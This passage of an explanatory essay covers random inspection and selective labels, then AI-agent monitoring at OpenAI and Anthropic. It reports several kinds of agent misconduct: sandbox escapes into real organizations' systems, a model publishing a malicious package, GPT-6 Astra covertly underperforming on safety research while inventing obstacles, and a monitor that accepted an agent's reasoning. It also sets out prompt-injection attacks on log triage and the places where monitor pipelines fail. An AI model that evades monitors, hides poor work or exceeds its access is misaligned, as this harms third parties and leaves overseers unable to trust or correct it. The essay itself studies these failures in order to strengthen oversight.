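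*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested several defenses on synthetic logs. With no defense, manipulation succeeded in 26.6% of cases on average. Marking the log text as untrusted data reduced this to 17.3%, and adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%. Marking the text and restricting the model to a fixed set of answers gave the lowest rate, 11.8%. These averages include attack methods that failed completely, and a real attacker would choose one that works, so the remaining risk is higher than 11.8%. The study tested only GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

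Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording where each piece of text came from and requiring the model to cite the specific fields that support a benign judgment. They would let the model recommend inaction only if software can check the evidence. Summaries were easier to manipulate than labels, which is a good reason to show inspectors the original evidence along with any summary.

Language models that rank ordinary documents have the same weakness. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) follows up earlier work in which text inside a document changed how a language model ranked it. A more capable model may resist better. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and manipulated text moved documents about half as far in the larger model's rankings. These tests are only indirect evidence about alert queues, because their aim was to move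 a document up, while an intruder wants an alert to move down.

A cautious team could let the language model raise an alert's priority but never lower it below a score based on facts outsiders can't easily change, such as the importance of the affected machine. Attackers might then try to raise the priority of worthless alerts, so the team would also need to cap how many inspections go to alerts the model has moved up.

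The team can also give every alert a minimum chance of inspection that doesn't depend on its score. If the minimum is 1% and the team selects each alert independently, an attack that raises 100 alerts has at least a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of having one inspected. An attack that raises a single alert might have only a 1% chance.

Even this protection takes a lot of work. At the supercomputing center, inspecting 1% of the alerts that reached people would mean about 138 inspections a day, or roughly a third to two-thirds of the analysts' working time. Grouping the alerts before drawing the sample would reduce the work, and the team could use the same inspections to estimate what its ranking misses.

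## Random checks and the measurement of what was missed

The ordinary records of a ranked queue don't show what the ranking missed. In the earlier example, the inspector checked the 500 highest-ranked of 10,000 items and found 16 of the 20 bad ones. The records would have been the same if the batch had contained only 16 bad items and the model had ranked all of them in the top 500. To learn about the other four, someone has to inspect items that the model ranked low.

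### Verdicts that exist only for inspected items

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. A label is the known outcome for an item, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which items have one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, *verification bias*, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they have chosen for further tests. Lenders have the problem too, because they learn whether applicants repay only if they lend to them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants misstated the models' accuracy for all applicants.

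Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which a model scores each item, the organization sees the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold, and the results shape the next model. If the team in the example trains only on inspected items, the four missed items will be absent from the next model's training data. If the team assumes that uninspected items are harmless, the four will be mislabeled in the training data, and the next model may rank similar items even lower.

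A model can also stop learning even though it keeps getting new verdicts. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim. Two features of a claim, each between 0 and 1, determined its chance of being fraudulent, and the model had to learn a weight for each. The insurer always chose a claim with both features at 1. The results of those investigations depended only on the sum of the two weights, so the model could learn that the weights added up to 2 but not that each was 1. After 1,000 investigations, its estimates had settled on the wrong values. When the insurer drew claims at random, with higher-scored claims more likely to be drawn, the estimates settled on the right values. Real claims are more varied, so a real insurer would probably learn more from its top-ranked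 cases.

### The feedback loop in predictive policing

The best-known model of such a loop, from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), represents police patrols as draws from an urn. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The mix of colors is the model's estimate of where crime happens, and it also sets each area's chance of getting the next patrol.

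If crime is equally common in areas A and B and the urn starts with one ball of each color, the long-run share of patrols sent to A is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. If officers instead discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share sent to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

That outcome can take a very long time, though. By a rough calculation, if each area starts with 100 balls, B would still get only about 70% of patrols after officers had discovered a million crimes there. The loop works faster when crime rates differ more and old records lose their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland over 1,000 days, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The simulated police eventually sent every patrol to the area with 57% of the crime.

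Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where the police patrol. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries and match the true crime rates, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, close to the correct 52.4%.

But victims don't report crime equally everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of its residents. They trained a model only on crimes that victims reported, so crimes discovered by police didn't feed back into its training data. On average, the model predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where they reported 28%.

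A field trial in Los Angeles found no sign of added racial bias. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared days on which officers patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm with days on which analysts chose the areas. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas, but those areas had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes rather than arrests, which should weaken any feedback loop. The trial lasted less than nine months in each police division and compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same blind spots, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of retraining.

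Simpler methods can create feedback loops as well. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol, a commercial prediction method, with hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to places where past crimes cluster. PredPol was generally more accurate and spread patrols more fairly, but its patrols became more uneven across neighborhoods in every scenario. Racial bias didn't grow steadily and sometimes shrank for a while, usually because the pattern of recorded crime had shifted. Some scenarios trended toward over-policing White neighborhoods. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The urn model therefore shows how a runaway loop can arise, but it doesn't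 reliably predict how large or fast the effect will be in a particular city.

### Weighting findings by the chance of inspection

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discounting discoveries in places where police go often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software throws away 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The extra patrols and the extra discarding cancel out, so the remaining records reflect the crime rates. This is a variant of the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, a method from survey statistics that keeps all the records but gives them different weights. A team with an inspection queue can apply it in four steps:

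1. Give every item a chance of inspection above zero, even if it is small.
2. Let a random number generator choose the items, and record the probability each item had.
3. Inspect the chosen items as usual.
4. Divide each finding by the item's probability of inspection, and add up the results.

As a formula, the estimated number of bad items is

Σ yᵢ / pᵢ,

where the sum covers the inspected items, yᵢ is 1 if item i is bad and 0 if it isn't, and pᵢ is its probability of inspection. The estimate is right on average because a bad item with a 5% chance of inspection counts as 20 whenever it is inspected, and 0.05 × 20 = 1.

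Suppose a model sorts 10,000 insurance claims into 1,000 with high scores and 9,000 with low scores. The insurer investigates a random 500 of the high-scored claims (p = 0.5) and finds 100 frauds. It also investigates a random 450 of the low-scored claims (p = 0.05) and finds nine. The estimated total is

100 / 0.5 + 9 / 0.05 = 200 + 180 = 380.

In the raw results, 100 of the 109 frauds, or 92%, had high scores. After weighting, an estimated 200 of 380 frauds, or 53%, had high scores. The model is much worse than it looks in the insurer's unweighted records. The estimate of 180 frauds in the low-scored group is rough because it rests on nine findings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80 to about 340.

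The insurer can use the same weights when it retrains the model, so that rarely inspected claims count in proportion to their real numbers. The recorded probabilities must match the ones used to select claims. If investigators replace awkward cases with easier ones, the recorded probabilities are wrong, which makes the estimate wrong too.

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being inspected. If the inspector never opens anything below rank 500, there are no findings from the lower ranks to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even if the data include everything relevant.

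### How many clean checks are enough

If an inspector checks 100 random items from the uninspected remainder and finds nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the remainder is bad. This is because if a share r were bad, the chance of 100 clean checks would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is 2.95%. In general, n clean checks give an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Bounding the rate at 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean checks. Auditors call this *discovery sampling* when they set a maximum tolerable rate and choose a sample large enough to probably include at least one bad item if the true rate is higher.

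In the running example, four of the 9,500 items in the remainder are bad. The following table shows what different numbers of random checks would reveal.

| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one of the four | Number of bad items that could remain if the checks find none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | up to about 280 |
| 500 | 19% | up to about 55 |
| 3,000 | 78% | up to 7 |
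| 5,000 | 95% | up to 4 |

A hundred clean checks are almost no evidence that the ranking works. They are consistent with 3% of the remainder being bad, and 3.2% of the 500 top-ranked items were bad, so the team could not rule out that bad items were almost as common in the remainder. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four bad items, it would need about 5,000 checks, ten times its inspection budget.

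Weighting doesn't solve this. If the team checks 500 of the 9,500 at random, each item has a 1 in 19 chance of being picked, so each bad item found counts as 19. The estimate averages four, which is the true number, but for any single batch it can only be 0, 19, 38 or a higher multiple of 19, and about 81% of the time it will be 0.

A practical way to get enough random checks is to pool them over time. Fifty checks in each of 60 batches add up to 3,000, and if all of them are clean, they bound the rate of bad items at 0.1%. This bound applies to the average over all 60 batches, so a new kind of bad item that appeared in the last few could easily go unnoticed. It also assumes that inspectors recognize every bad item they check. If they recognize only 80%, the bound rises to 0.125%.

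### Samples of discarded documents

Lawyers have used such samples for years. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. Reviewers often read the documents in an order set by a model and stop when they seem to have found most of the relevant ones. They can then read a random sample of the unreviewed documents to estimate what share of those documents are relevant. This share is called the *elusion*, and it is the same quantity as the residual risk.

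One common test, *accept on zero*, lets the review end if a random sample of the unreviewed documents contains no relevant ones. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that teams misuse this test by repeating it until they pass. After each failure, they add the sample to the training data and continue the review before testing again. Suppose 3% of the unreviewed documents are relevant, and further review doesn't change that. A sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of passing, but a team that tries five times has about a 22% chance of passing at least once. A team should therefore report how many times it tested, or set a stricter standard for each new attempt.

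Low elusion also doesn't guarantee high recall, and measuring recall takes many inspections. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an example in which estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of all documents are relevant, the sample needs about 38,500 documents. In the running example only 0.2% of items are bad, so the same precision would take about 192,500 random inspections, or more than 19 complete batches.

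*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately samples can measure recall. It also objects to testing the model but not the keyword searches that remove documents beforehand. The same objection applies to any queue from which items are filtered out in advance.

### Random tax audits

Alongside its targeted audits, the IRS runs random ones through the National Research Program. The program selected about 15,000 returns a year, although the number was falling, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The agency groups taxpayers by income and claimed credits, then selects returns at random from each group. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, while targeted audits cover specific issues.

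The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, then put at $441 billion a year. The audits also help the agency discover new kinds of noncompliance and provide the training data for the DIF scores that help select returns for targeted audits. The IRS doesn't train DIF on the targeted audits, so the scores don't directly affect their own training data.

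The two main weaknesses of random audits are that they burden many people who did nothing wrong and miss whatever auditors can't find. The IRS adjusts its estimates to account for misreporting that is hard to detect, but the estimates may be most uncertain for people with very high incomes.

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, studied whether one set of audits could both collect money and measure noncompliance. They used returns from the random audits of 2006 to 2014, treating them as if they were the whole tax system. For each year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, later received the audit results for those 600, and estimated the average underpayment across all the returns.

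Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, groups returns with similar scores into bins. It picks a bin at random, favoring those with high scores, and then a return at random within that bin. Each return then has a known chance of an audit, so the program can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The table compares this method with others. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and spread is how much they varied between repeated simulations.

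| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some random; model makes the estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Mostly highest, some random; estimate uses only the random audits | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
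| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions found the most money, although its lead over the mixed methods was within the margin of error. In the insurance simulation, by contrast, always choosing the top claim stopped the model from learning. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the tax model's errors and the changing mix of returns provided enough variety for the model to learn. The program also started with two years of fully random audits and always chose from a random sample, which the IRS could not do with all its returns.

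Choosing only the highest-ranked cases biased the estimate of the total. Adaptive bin sampling nearly removed the bias, but its estimates had a spread of 31%, so a single estimate could easily be off by a third. When bias and spread are combined, the mixed method with a model-based estimate has the lowest typical error in the table, about 10%. Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. That is a good reason for an agency that has to defend a published figure to avoid them, but a company that only wants a rough idea of its losses might reasonably use them.

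### Planted items

A team can avoid the problem of rarity by planting bad items itself. Many airports use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The hit rate is the share of planted threats that a screener reports. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate is too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The planted images also make threats appear more often, which should help with the low-prevalence effect.

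The hit rate is informative only if the images resemble real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase, so placing more threats inside bags would make the images more realistic.

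The airport's hit rate was 88%, which the researchers think probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. The unrealistic images alone can't have raised it much, because even if screeners caught all of them, they must have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. The larger uncertainty is whether a real attacker would hide a weapon better than the weapons in the realistic images are hidden. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

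Threat image projection tests the inspector. To test a ranker, a team has to plant items before the scoring step and count how many reach the inspector. If 80 of 100 do, recall for that kind of item is 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. For rare items, a random sample would have to be far larger to give the same precision. But this method can't measure how common real bad items are or test for kinds of attack nobody has thought of. Tests of AI monitors with synthetic attacks have the same limits.

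### Dividing the budget

Every random inspection uses time that the team could have spent on a top-ranked item. Suppose the team in the example replaces the 50 lowest-ranked of its 500 inspections with random checks, and those 50 would have found one of the 16 bad items. The team then finds about 6% fewer bad items per batch. The random checks will rarely make up for this, because they find a bad item only about once in 38 batches. In return, the team gets a measurement, but it needs 60 batches to reach 3,000 random checks.

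Inspecting only the top-ranked items can be right if later checks will find the misses anyway, as when the full test suite runs every night or people eventually read every X-ray. Random checks would add little in these cases.

When uninspected items never get a verdict, the simplest arrangement is to reserve a fixed share of the inspection budget for items drawn at random from the rest of the queue. This suits a team that doesn't know where its misses are, and the results are easy to explain to a regulator. Random inspections meant to deter attackers can serve as this sample if the team records each item's probability of being selected.

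Random items are not always the best ones for improving the model. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes ways to use part of an inspection budget for exploration. One is to pick transactions the model is uncertain about, since a random draw may waste inspections on cases where the model is already confident. But a team that explores only uncertain cases will never see the worst misses, which are bad items the model confidently rates as harmless. The paper also describes picking mostly uncertain items and occasionally random ones, which is a sensible choice for a team that mainly wants a better model.

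Revelas and colleagues propose that the insurer draw claims in proportion to their scores. In the running example, if the scores are accurate, the top 500 items account for 16 of the 20 expected bad items, so they would get 400 of the 500 inspections. The team would find about 13 bad items per batch instead of 16. Missing about three more bad items is a large loss for 100 random checks per batch, and the loss would be much larger if the model overstated the risk of the 9,500 low-ranked items. Drawing by score makes more sense when bad items are fairly common, or when most misses are probably just below the cutoff.

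Any method that depends on scores also needs a minimum probability of inspection. If an item had a 1 in 10,000 chance of inspection and turns out to be bad, it counts as 10,000 bad items in the estimate and outweighs every other finding. Henderson and colleagues set a minimum chance for each bin, which made their estimates steadier, and they still found large amounts of unpaid tax.

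## Monitoring AI agents with models that flag and people who judge

AI companies have to inspect the work that their own models produce. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with little help, for example by editing code and running commands. Each task leaves a *transcript* of what the agent read, wrote and did. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. Such an agent could use its access to sabotage safety research or break into someone else's systems, and there are too many transcripts for staff to read them all.

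### From transcript to verdict

The usual safeguard is *offline monitoring*, which reviews the work after the agent has done it:

1. A second model, the *monitor*, reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones.
2. Filters, which are often models too, discard flags that look like false alarms and may summarize the rest.
3. People read some of what remains, decide whether the agent did anything wrong, and choose a response.

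People give the verdict on the transcripts that reach them. But if a transcript isn't flagged, the agent's work stands by default, so the monitor and the filters clear nearly everything. This is auto-closing unless the company also has people read some of the transcripts that the models cleared.

Anthropic comes closer to pure prioritization when it screens training environments, the simulated tasks used to train a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes models scoring each environment for incentives to seek power and people reviewing the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic hasn't measured how well this works, and it didn't catch every problematic environment before training on it.

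### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the end of a session, then assigns a category and a severity level. The system covered at least 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had processed tens of millions of transcripts in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 reached the moderate level and went to people for review, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

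A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read in full. Unlike security analysts who can't keep up with their alerts, OpenAI's reviewers were limited by the monitor's threshold rather than by their own time. If "tens of millions" means 10 to 100 million, they saw between one transcript in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

A good monitor of rare misbehavior should send people very few transcripts, so that share isn't alarming in itself. OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure, on real traffic, how much misbehavior was in the transcripts that weren't sent to people. It did say that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, plus others that nobody had reported. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways.

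*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that agreement with employees' reports means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. If employees report only the 10 obvious incidents out of 100, a monitor that flags those 10 and 30 of the others catches 100% of the reported incidents but only 40% of all incidents.

Having people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give better evidence, but it would reduce privacy, because they would read the work of colleagues nobody had reason to suspect. OpenAI considers it an advantage that people see only the interactions that look problematic.

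METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, later tested OpenAI's monitoring from the inside and estimated lower coverage. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR estimated that the monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure, which covered coding traffic some months earlier. But METR's estimate concerns the stronger models, whose misbehavior could do the most damage, and it would mean that the monitor could not flag anything in about 6% to 25% of their traffic.

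### More flags than readers at Anthropic

Anthropic's monitor raises far more flags than people can read, which is the opposite of OpenAI's problem. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.5 that checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It also reviewed earlier actions in the transcript, so it covered more than 10% of all actions. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller Claude model removed common kinds of false alarm, and another summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

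Pistillo and colleagues report that by August the monitors were flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week and people were reading about 50. The number of flags had grown tenfold, but the number of transcripts people read had grown only two and a half times, so the share of flagged transcripts that a person read in full fell from about 0.2% to 0.05%. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people were reading roughly one in every one to two million transcripts.

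Hiring enough people to read all 100,000 transcripts isn't practical. At 15 minutes each, the transcripts would take 25,000 hours a week to read, which is full-time work for 625 people. Whether reading 50 of them is enough depends almost entirely on how well the filters choose them.

Employees also see some of the agents' actions as they happen. Anthropic's coding tool prompts its user to approve certain commands before it runs them. The company considers this review weak because nearly every command is harmless, so users stop being careful. Most users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without approval. Programmers who rarely see a dangerous command seem subject to the same low-prevalence effect as airport screeners.

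### Losses that multiply from stage to stage

In its February tests, Anthropic's monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts with subtle attacks, 98% of 46 from one outside group, all 37 from another, and all five real transcripts that staff had altered to include an attack. These are good results, although five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. They apply only to the monitor, and Anthropic hadn't tested the filter that came after it. GovAI's main criticism is that outsiders therefore can't tell how many test attacks would have reached a person. It recommends that companies do five things:

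1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

To see why these figures matter, suppose agents produce 1,000 harmful transcripts and each stage of a monitoring pipeline performs fairly well on the ones that reach it.

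| Stage | Share that gets through | Harmful transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the transcript | 95% | 950 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 855 |
| The filter keeps the flag | 80% | 684 |
| A person reads it | 70% | 479 |
| The person recognizes the harm | 85% | 407 |

This company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, even though its staff would recognize only 41% of the harmful transcripts. If it also reported GovAI's first three figures, which would be 95%, 50% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) and 85%, readers could multiply them to get the 41%.

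The separate rates also show where an improvement would help most. A monitor that flagged 99% of attacks would raise the total only to 45%, while having people read everything the filter kept would raise it to 58%. A company that tests only its monitor would probably work on improving the monitor instead.

A recall of 41% per transcript may be acceptable if the behavior repeats. If an agent does the same harmful thing in five transcripts and the pipeline's misses are independent, people have a 93% chance of catching at least one. But if the monitor never flags that kind of harm, they will catch none.

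According to Pistillo and colleagues, by August Anthropic had still not run extensive evaluations of its summaries and human review, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The researchers propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity, as airports do with images of weapons, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people and models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

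### Delay before anyone acts

Offline monitoring always involves a delay during which the agent can keep working. Pistillo and colleagues divide this delay into the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the human review, and from the review to the remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. About nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have saved little time.

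Anthropic's reviews take longer. They almost always happen within a week, or within a few days when a model is new. That is fast enough to find a pattern of bad behavior and correct it in the next model, but too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage.

A serious incident could also produce many flags at once. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that clearing 5,000 flags at 50 a week would take nearly two years. The figure is pessimistic, and they acknowledge that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. Flags from one incident would also tend to be similar, so reviewers could group them as security teams do. Still, a team that normally reviews 50 transcripts a week would have little practice handling 5,000.

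### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar behavior in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude's task is to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access in some tests.

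Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, the company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. The two victims Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed anything.

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search to disclose the incidents quickly, and that this search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The search apparently missed the break-in because its transcript was in that set. If so,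 reading the 141,006 transcripts under review more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

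Neither step ranked the transcripts. The first scan dropped about 472 million of them, or 98%, in effect giving a verdict that they contained no break-in. Scanning for addresses was sensible, because an agent that attacks a system over the internet will usually leave one in its transcript. Claude then gave the verdict on most of the remaining 9.2 million. People chose which transcripts to search and investigated the incidents that the search found. Anthropic's description of the search doesn't mention people checking the transcripts that Claude cleared.

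People could not have reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts in Claude's place. At 15 minutes each, the work would take 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,100 working years, and the runs in which Claude broke into real systems each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. With so many transcripts and so few bad ones, the realistic alternative to a model's verdict was no inspection.

The search found all four known incidents, which is evidence that it was reliable. If those four were typical, the result would rule out a recall below about 47% with 95% confidence. They may not be typical, though, since an AI search had already found three of them. A random audit wouldn't settle the matter either, because even after 3,000 clean checks of the transcripts that the first scan dropped, about 470,000 bad ones could remain. Planting more realistic break-ins of different kinds would be a better test.

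The human verdicts changed too. In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Researchers later reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. They concluded that Claude had tended to disregard signs that the systems were real and had been reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

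### Errors shared by the monitor and the agent

The same statements misled a monitor. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the three incidents from its July report, and they caught two but missed the one that worried the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. The monitor accepted the agent's reasoning that none of this was real. But Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviors reliably, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents.

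A monitor that adopts the agent's conclusion provides no independent check on it. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when researchers showed them one piece of output at a time, without the earlier context. So the model could interpret the evidence better than it had during the incident. There is a similar case for having radiologists record a verdict before they see the software's score. A company could have one monitor judge only the agent's actions and their results, and a second read the agent's reasoning as well. Dropping the reasoning altogether would be a mistake, because it can reveal risky behavior that the actions don't.

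A monitor and an agent can also make the same mistake independently, especially if they were trained similarly. In Anthropic's February pipeline, the agent, the monitor, the filter and the summarizer were all Claude models. The researcher at the end of the pipeline worked mostly from the summaries, so an error in them could mislead the researcher too.

Adding a second monitor helps much less when the two miss many of the same harmful transcripts. Suppose each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful transcripts get past both monitors. If 5% of harmful transcripts are of a kind that neither monitor ever detects, and the other misses are independent, about 5.3% get past both. To find out which case applies, a company has to run both monitors on the same test attacks and compare the individual misses, because each monitor's recall is 90% in both cases.

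*Collusion* is a different risk, in which the monitor recognizes the misbehavior and lets it pass. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab that lists collusion among the recognized risks of its monitoring, because the monitor and the agent are built on the same kind of model. The Mythos 5 case isn't evidence of collusion. The monitor there seems to have made a mistake rather than knowingly let misbehavior pass, and Anthropic found no sign of coordination between agents in any of the four incidents.

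Using a different company's model or an older one as the monitor should reduce both problems, but a weaker model may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. The best choice probably depends on the kind of harm. A weaker monitor may notice that an agent has contacted an outside system, but finding a subtle flaw in a research result may require the strongest model available.

### Work that is worse than it should be

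Some misbehavior doesn't look bad in any single transcript. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when the work was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior.

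One possible reason is that an inspector can learn almost nothing about covert underperformance from a single failed item. The model failed 84% of items when the work had nothing to do with safety and 90% when it did, so a failure is only about 1.07 times as likely under covert underperformance as without it. Detecting it requires comparing failure rates between the two kinds of work, and a better ranking of individual transcripts can't replace that comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, a company would need roughly 490 items of each kind, and more if items from the same task tend to fail together.

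Staff who read the transcripts, however, had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In March, OpenAI's monitor had flagged everything that employees reported. By November, employees had noticed behavior that the monitors mostly missed, which is a good reason for people to keep reading some of the work themselves.

Some of this behavior may not have been bad. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI said that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The concealment is the problem for oversight, because a company can respond to a refusal but may mistake deliberately poor work for the model's best.

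### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals or takes actions its developers didn't intend. METR examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

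METR's best guess was that the conclusion is right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

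If METR is right, monitoring wasn't the main reason the risk was low in the summer of 2026, and we will have to rely on it more as models become more capable. The missing measurements are therefore more urgent than one might conclude from the small number of incidents so far.

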